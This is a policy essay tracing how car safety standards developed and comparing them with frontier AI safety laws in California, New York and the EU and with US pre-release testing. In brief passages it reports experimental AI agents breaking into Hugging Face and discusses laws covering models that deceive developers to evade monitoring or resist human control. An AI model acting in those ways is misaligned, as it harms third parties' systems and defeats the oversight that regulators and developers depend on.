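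The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act let the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set minimum standards for all new vehicles, with fines for companies that broke them. A standard had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms, so that a company could tell whether its car complied. Congress expected the agency to push companies to develop safety technology they would not have pursued on their own, and it made cost a secondary concern.

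The first twenty rules took effect in January 1968 and were more modest, mostly requiring what companies were already doing. Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, examined 18 life-saving technologies that federal rules eventually required in cars. Every one had appeared on some cars before its rule took effect, and 14 were already on at least half of new cars. Such rules still protect people who buy cars that would otherwise lack the technology. Companies may also have adopted some of the technologies early because of the purchasing standards and the expected law.

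### The fight over airbags

All new cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but most people did not wear them. As late as 1983, surveys found that only about 14 percent of drivers did. NHTSA therefore wanted *passive restraints*, which protect people even if they do nothing. The best-known example is the airbag. In a crash, a sensor detects the sudden slowdown and triggers a charge that fills the bag with gas in about a twentieth of a second. Another example is the automatic seat belt, which wraps around the occupant when the door closes.

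The agency first required passive restraints in a 1970 rule and later set a deadline of August 1975 for the front seats of all new cars. To comply, a company had to crash a car into a barrier with dummies in the front seats and show that the forces on them stayed below certain limits. Carmakers sued. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court agreed that NHTSA could demand technology that was not yet ready for the market. But it found that the test was not objective, because the agency had not specified the dummy precisely enough. The stiffness of the neck could vary, for example, so the same car might pass with one dummy and fail with another. NHTSA could not enforce the requirement until it had specified the dummy more precisely.

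The ruling did not affect the ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their belts. Ford had promoted it as an alternative to airbags. NHTSA opposed it, but accepted it as an option after Ford executives met President Nixon and the White House applied pressure. Interlocks appeared on 1974 models. Drivers hated them, and NHTSA lost public support as a result. Even a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Supporters estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned them in 1974, along with any belt warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds.

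For the next decade, airbag policy depended largely on who was president. The Ford administration shelved the passive restraint requirement in 1976 and asked companies to run a voluntary trial instead. The Carter administration issued a new rule in 1977, starting with 1982 models. The Reagan administration, which had promised to help a struggling industry, canceled it in 1981. GM had already sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, so by then the main obstacles were cost and politics.

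NHTSA justified the cancellation by saying that carmakers planned to meet the rule almost entirely with automatic belts that owners could detach, so it could no longer be sure the rule would save many lives. Insurance companies, which pay for crash injuries, challenged the decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the agency should have considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. The Court held that an agency must justify repealing a rule as carefully as adopting one. The majority opinion remarked that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag. The ruling kept alive a requirement that another court had delayed in 1972.

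In 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a rule requiring passive restraints in all new cars by the 1990 model year, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws first. Carmakers campaigned for such laws to avoid the requirement, so the rule helped to spread seat belt laws too. Many states passed them, but too few met the federal conditions to cancel the requirement. Belt use rose to about half of drivers by 1990.

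GSA also bought about 5,000 Ford sedans with airbags for the 1985 model year, which tested the airbags on real roads. Once drivers began to want airbags, companies competed to supply them. In 1991, when most companies were already moving toward airbags in both front seats, Congress required them in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

Some carmakers warned in the 1970s that airbags could kill children and small adults who sat too close, and they were right. NHTSA's test required airbags to protect an average-sized man who was not wearing a belt, and the force this took could kill a smaller person. Airbags killed nearly 300 people, most of them children, before changes to the test and the design largely solved the problem. They also saved about 2,500 lives in 2002 alone, by NHTSA's estimate. The companies knew more about the technology than the regulator did and had strong reasons to exaggerate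 its problems, so officials had difficulty telling a real warning from a delaying tactic.

### From rules to recalls

The airbag was an extreme case of a common problem. Companies could challenge a rule in court before anyone had tried to comply with it. Judges wanted evidence that the technology would work in ordinary use, but little existed if companies had not yet installed it. Mashaw and Harfst report that courts decided ten cases over NHTSA's rules between 1968 and 1978, and that the agency lost six, including one over antilock brakes for trucks.

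NHTSA had much more success with recalls, in which a company must repair a defect in vehicles it has already sold. Congress had added this power to the 1966 act almost as an afterthought. To win a recall case, the agency only had to show that a part important to safety had failed in more than a trivial number of vehicles. It did not have to explain the cause or point to an accident. In 1974, the year it banned the interlock, Congress required companies to make these repairs for free and gave NHTSA stronger powers to investigate. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980.

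Recalls suit a government that follows an industry, because officials can study an existing product and do not have to prove what engineers could achieve. But recalls do less for safety, because they can fix a faulty brake but cannot make companies add protection that a car was never designed to have. A federal survey in 2008 traced only 2.4 percent of crashes to a failure of the vehicle, and some of those failures came from age or poor maintenance.

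The legal scholar Cary Coglianese disputes the idea that NHTSA retreated from making rules. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the agency had continued to issue many regulations and that recalls had not increased after its court defeats. But his own figures show that final rule documents fell from an average of 49 a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in the following decade. More importantly, Mashaw and Harfst show that the later rules achieved much less. In a federal analysis of lives saved in 2002, seven standards from the early 1970s or earlier accounted for 97.5 percent of the lives saved by federal rules. One of the seven, the standard on belts and airbags, had been revised many times.

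Since about 2000 NHTSA has issued more important rules, but usually after companies had begun adopting the technology themselves. For example, by the time NHTSA required electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, carmakers had already fitted it to many models and planned to add it to most of the rest. Companies rarely sue over a rule like that. Mashaw and Harfst argue that people may have died because NHTSA waited for the industry.

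### How many lives the rules saved

The traffic death rate is now a fifth of what it was when Congress acted. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, compared with 5.50 in 1966. About 36,640 people died in 2025. At the 1966 rate, about 183,000 would have died over the same number of miles.

Most of that difference cannot simply be credited to the act, since the rate had also fallen by 77 percent in the 45 years before it. Better roads, better emergency medicine and less drunk driving all helped. NHTSA estimated that without the vehicle safety technology introduced after 1960, the death rate for people inside cars and light trucks would still have fallen to 2.18 by 2002. The actual rate was 1.25. By that estimate, nearly three-quarters of the decline would have happened anyway, but the technology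 prevented more than 40 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in 2002.

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives the largest federal estimate, crediting the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. This overstates the effect of the rules, because the underlying research also counts equipment that companies installed voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63 percent of the monetary value of the benefits to federal requirements. If the same share applies to deaths prevented, the rules saved about 540,000 lives. That figure is uncertain, but the rules would have been worthwhile even if it were far too high, since the same analysis found that their benefits were worth almost 19 times their cost.

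### Peltzman's objection

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced total deaths. He reasoned that drivers accept some risk in return for getting somewhere faster or paying less attention. If a car protects them better, a given speed is less dangerous to them, so they drive more aggressively. They may survive the extra crashes, but pedestrians and cyclists don't have a car to protect them. Peltzman found that additional deaths outside cars canceled out the lives saved inside them.

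*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited other studies that found seat belts and federally required designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. That evidence alone could not settle the dispute, because Peltzman's claim depended on what happened to people outside the cars.

Later studies tested the combined effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering improvements far outweighed it. *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down* (Chirinko and Harper, 1992) came closer to Peltzman's findings, with a considerable offset, though its estimates were imprecise. It predicted that compulsory restraints combined with higher speed limits would reduce deaths only modestly. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav,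 2003) used data on actual belt use in every state. It found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, with no significant sign that it made people drive more dangerously. But the reduction was much smaller than NHTSA assumed, which is another reason to treat the federal totals with caution.

Most of this research suggests that riskier driving offsets at most part of the benefit of safety rules. Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He still maintains that people respond to safety rules by taking more risks, and says the remaining argument is over how much more in each case.

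## AI company safety policies that became law

The first federal car safety standards mostly required what carmakers were already doing. California, New York and the EU have taken a similar approach to frontier AI by building on *frontier safety policies*, in which labs state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and two years later California required the largest developers to have one.

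### From promises to policies

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also promised to report publicly on what their models could do and to guard their *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The commitments were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues. They did not define how bad a test result had to be before a company should act, or what the company should then do.

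Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added both. It set out a series of safety levels, modeled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, Anthropic had to strengthen its security and safeguards before releasing it. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would pause training.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models' risk from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI said it would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards, or keep developing one that still rated critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defined similar danger levels but was less definite about how the company would respond.

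That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries agreed to publish policies of this kind by February 2025. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model it could not keep below that level. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft by the deadline and did not publish a finished policy until August 2025.

The three original policies have changed a good deal since. Under Anthropic's February 2026 version, the company publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for its safety work, but no longer makes a general promise to pause. OpenAI's April 2025 version has two danger levels. A model that reaches "high" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks,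 manipulation, automated AI research and models that might resist human control. The company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model that has reached a danger level, and before some large internal uses.

### SB 1047

In 2024, state senator Scott Wiener tried to turn this practice into law and go further. His bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

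Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. After it was amended, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), eight of the state's members of Congress also took the unusual step of intervening. The bill passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a risky setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He also warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

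Newsom's explanation for vetoing SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and also makes no distinction between risky and harmless settings. The bills differ mainly in the duties they place on companies. SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a company had taken too little care, while SB 53 mostly requires the company to publish its own rules and follow them.

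### SB 53

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report (Bommasani et al.) recommended an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies would disclose more about their safety practices, and whistleblowers, outside evaluators and incident reports would help the state check those disclosures. The report did not endorse any bill, but according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener rewrote SB 53 to include these ideas within weeks of the report's final version.

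An analysis for the California Assembly listed Anthropic among the supporters of the state's AI safety bill and several technology trade groups among its opponents. Lobbying weakened the bill further, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

In the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published safety policies as best practice, but that some companies' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. By their own account, they were turning the leading labs' existing practice into law and extending it to the rest.

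The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on *large frontier developers*, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must:

- publish a safety policy, follow it, and review it at least once a year;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
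- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

The policy must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, and it does not require a company to hold back a model that crosses one of the company's own thresholds. But if a company promises in its policy to hold back such a model, breaking that promise is illegal.

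A smaller company that trains a frontier model has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk. But the act's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that ignores these duties faces no fine under the act. California might still sue it under a more general law.

Companies have 15 days to report a *critical safety incident*, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, where a catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get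 around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The first big test of these definitions came in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Pho, the state said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold. It had not physically hurt anyone, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Wiener blamed the decision to abandon his earlier bill. In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself had since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

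The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who notices a problem must rely on California's older, more general protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this limit to late amendments.

### New York's RAISE Act

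New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The original, tougher version prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended law closely tracks California's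 SB 53, with a few important differences.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. The original bill covered models whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version also drops the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cuts the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million.

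New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also put a stronger regulator in charge of the law. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, whereas New York's Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers and will have broad power to write further rules for AI developers. The department could therefore make the requirements stricter without new legislation. Companies must comply from January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, they must also start filing disclosures with the state on that date.

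### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on AI companies regardless of what they have promised. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a *systemic risk*. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, keep them secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then.

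Those requirements are too general for an engineer to act on, so the European Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice, with companies and other groups commenting on the drafts. The safety chapter, published in July 2025, resembles an expanded frontier safety policy. A company that signs must write a safety framework with risk levels defined by what a model can do, test for four dangers, and say in advance what risk it would accept. The dangers are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

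Signing the code is optional. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the act and show the Commission's AI Office how it does so.

An important difference from SB 53 is that a company that signs the code may proceed with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and it must send its reasoning to the AI Office. The company still decides what risk is acceptable, but officials can question its judgment. Under the act, the Commission can also order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that neither American law provides.

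Reporting deadlines under the code depend on the harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health, property or the environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that EU law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that the rules may not cover similar incidents in the future.

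| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| What the company publishes | Safety policy, and a risk summary with each new model | Much the same | Summaries where needed to reduce risk; full versions go to the AI Office |
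| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Reported fines by early December 2026 | None | Not yet in force | None |

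All three laws borrow the same core from the labs, but the additions differ:

| | Copied from company practice | Added by the law |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds chosen by the company, a published policy, a report with each model | Fines for breaking the policy, confidential reports on internal use, incident reports, a ban on misleading statements, whistleblower protection |
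| New York RAISE Act | The same, mostly by way of SB 53 | Faster incident reports, and a regulator that can write further rules |
| EU AI Act and safety chapter | Tests, thresholds, safeguards and model reports | A duty to reduce risk whatever the policy contains, official review, power to recall a model, fines that grow with revenue |

### The size of the fines

California's maximum fine is fixed at $1 million, so it matters less the richer a company is. The fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion.

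The maximum fine under the EU act is 3 percent of a company's annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, 3 percent is $15 million, roughly the same as the fixed amount. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is $600 million. That company would have to commit 600 separate violations of SB 53 to risk the same amount in California.

A fine can still hurt a company through bad publicity, or by helping a customer or investor who later sues. SB 53 gives prosecutors a fairly easy case if a company plainly breaks a written promise. But a $1 million fine gives a company little reason to delay a new model if the delay would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in lost sales.

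### The first attempts at enforcement

California has so far relied on older laws to take a frontier lab to court. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed his investigation.

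The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which is far less than SB 53 allows. But it also wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and surrender any profits from them. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, which may explain why the state sued under a different law. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major lab had identified.

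A watchdog group, the Midas Project, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model that OpenAI had classed as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's policy required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' wishes, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the wording of its policy was ambiguous. In September the group said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

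The February dispute shows why laws like SB 53 are hard to enforce. A car either passes or fails a crash test, and courts required regulators to define the test precisely before applying it. SB 53 leaves the definitions to the company, so a vague policy is safer for the company than an exact one. A lab that promises to run a particular test before every release can break the law by skipping it once, but it could defend almost any conduct if it had promised only "appropriate" precautions.

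### When the company rewrites its policy

A company can also change its policy. Suppose a lab has promised to delay any model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Releasing such a model without delay would violate SB 53, unless the lab deleted the promise first. The lab has 30 days after a significant change to publish the new policy and a justification, so the public may not learn of the change until after the model is released. The state cannot reject the justification, though it could sue if the justification were misleading.

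AI companies have changed their policies often enough to make this a practical concern. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI weapons. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracked and reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In May, days before releasing a model that needed its stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

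Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, when it gave up its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. According to *Time* magazine, the company would now delay development only if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead.

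SB 53 may not have covered that change, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the California law, and described its older policy as voluntary. A lab can therefore limit its legally binding document to modest promises that are easy to keep, and put more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy.

Some changes have strengthened these policies. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with little training make biological weapons. That September, Google DeepMind added manipulation and resistance to human control to the risks its framework covers. Anthropic's 2026 policy also introduced regular public risk reports. But Anthropic, the first lab to promise to stop when safety work fell behind, has dropped that promise, which was the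 most important one in its original policy.

The EU's approach is less exposed to this problem. A company can rewrite its framework, but it still has a legal duty to reduce systemic risk and must send the AI Office the new version within five business days. New York's regulator could in principle write minimum standards too. California's officials have no general power to do so, so the legislature would have to amend the law to set them.

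### The case for making practice compulsory

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that a law based on company practice makes it harder for companies to abandon that practice quietly. A developer must keep publishing a policy on all ten subjects and explain any significant change. It can no longer stop reporting on new models because a rival has stopped. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it, despite its earlier commitments. A company that did this now with a model large enough to be covered by the law would probably be breaking California law.

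Voluntary commitments put the burden on the companies most willing to make them, but SB 53 also applies to competitors that did less. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish a safety report until the following month. The case that SB 53 steers companies is strongest for these competitors. The law probably changed little at Anthropic, which already published most of what it requires.

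Another argument is that governments need to learn before they can write stricter rules. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) on carrying out SB 53, describes a dilemma much like Collingridge's. It presents the law as a way to ease that dilemma by collecting evidence about the risks, and notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The risk summaries inform California officials about models that the public has not seen. This is more information than the FAA obtained during the "learning period" for passenger spaceflight.

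This argument depends on the reports containing useful information, and so far there is reason to doubt that they will. The incident reporting system did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which is a serious gap. Companies also have little obligation to help officials find out what went wrong. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require a report but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the company must keep. California's first annual summary of incidents, due in January 2027, will not name the companies involved.

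The state can also lose experts to AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report that shaped SB 53, now works at Anthropic. But one of the writers of *Trust but Verify* has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which is the kind of hiring needed to carry out the law. Some movement is inevitable in a small field, but the state has to compete for staff with the companies it is trying to oversee.

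SB 53 creates safety requirements, since a large developer can be fined for misleading the public or breaking its own policy. They are weaker than the first federal car standards because a developer can loosen its policy by publishing a new one. A carmaker in 1970 had to install seat belts even if it thought they were too expensive.

### Federal efforts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order also directed officials to look for ways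 to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Congress can override a state law, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. New York went ahead with the RAISE Act within days of the order, and Hochul signed the final version three months later. The order's threat may still have had some effect by giving states a reason to keep their laws similar and modest. But it is hard to tell how much, because Hochul was already negotiating the RAISE Act before the order and industry lobbyists were also pushing for similar, modest laws.

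California wrote SB 53 to allow for a future federal law. The act does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Once an equivalent federal standard exists, state officials may also let companies meet the incident reporting rules by following it.

The companies' position on federal regulation is mixed. In late September 2026, leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety rules. It is reasonable for companies to want a single national law instead of several slightly different state laws. The effect on safety would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress overrode them without adding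 duties of its own, companies would return to voluntary commitments.

### Ball's proposal for private regulators

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who has since joined OpenAI, doubts that either companies or an ordinary government agency should write the rules. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He also thinks laws based on model size go out of date, because developers keep finding new ways to improve models and today's largest model soon becomes ordinary. He would regulate the company as a whole, including its research practices and its internal use of AI.

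Under his plan, the government would license several private organizations to set safety standards and audit the labs. A lab could apply to any of them for certification, which would protect it from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. The protection would not cover a lab that behaved recklessly or deceitfully, and an organization could withdraw it from a lab that broke the standards. Officials would audit the organizations and could revoke the license of any that ignored violations.

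Ball's plan addresses the central weakness of SB 53 by preventing a lab from rewriting the standards on its own. It also gives companies a reason to join besides the fear of a fine. However, a lab could choose the most lenient organization. Ball expects official oversight to prevent this. But he wants to use private bodies because the government lacks expertise, and it would need much of that expertise to oversee them.

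Rewarding certification with a liability shield also has drawbacks. A shield granted to a young industry can outlast the conditions that justified it, as Section 230 did. If certification did little to improve safety, people harmed by the misuse of a model would have lost a way to seek compensation and gained little in return. The shield would also be worth most to companies that expected to be sued, and nobody yet knows how often courts would hold a developer responsible for what its customers did.

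California adopted part of the idea in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for recognizing independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes how the two laws fit together. The law firm WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that they would add to a patchwork of conflicting standards.

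The new laws govern who may check an AI company. SB 53 requires frontier labs to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require the labs to be checked. SB 1047 would have required annual audits, and California would have to pass another law to make them compulsory for frontier labs.

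## US government review of AI models before release

In the United States, only the federal government has tried to test frontier models before their developers release them, a practice called *pre-release review*. It began in 2024 as a small technical program in the Commerce Department, and by late 2026 the NSA had the leading role. No statute requires companies to take part, yet in June 2026 officials delayed one major release and forced another company to withdraw two models.

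### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, gave the government its first legal claim to information about frontier models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defense. A company using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department how it was protecting the model weights and report the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

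The rule required companies to give officials information, but officials had no say over the models. Companies ran the tests themselves and could release a model whatever the results were. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the proposal. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and AGORA's entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. California's SB 53 uses the order's computing threshold.

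The Biden administration had also set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Both companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would let outsiders test their models. They also had a practical reason to cooperate. The government classifies much of what it knows about nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, and a company cannot test for those dangers properly without that knowledge.

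The institute could suggest changes but could not delay a release. It tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model came out in October 2024, and published the results with its British counterpart a month later. The American testers had been able to get around the model's safeguards in most cases. Anthropic still released the model, which was defensible at the time because other companies' safeguards were also weak and the model could do much less damage than 2026 models.

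The agreements outlasted the change of president, and testing remained voluntary. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. He told it to focus on national security threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems.

### Mythos and the NSA

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software (mistakes in a program that an attacker can use to break in). According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the worry was that Mythos could reveal these mistakes faster than anyone could repair them. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave a preview version to about 150 organizations involved in cyber defense so they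 could start repairs.

A company had therefore decided by itself how to release one of the most powerful hacking tools yet developed, and officials began to take more interest. On May 5, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI planned to run some of the tests in classified environments, according to The Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026).

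*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) cited two sources in April who said the NSA was already using Mythos Preview, although its parent department, the Pentagon, was trying to cut Anthropic off in a separate dispute.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The White House planned to set out a formal review process in late May and invited AI executives to watch Trump sign the order. He called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. The order Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days and was otherwise nearly identical, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition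 to the draft, said the shorter period would let labs comply "without delaying new model releases."

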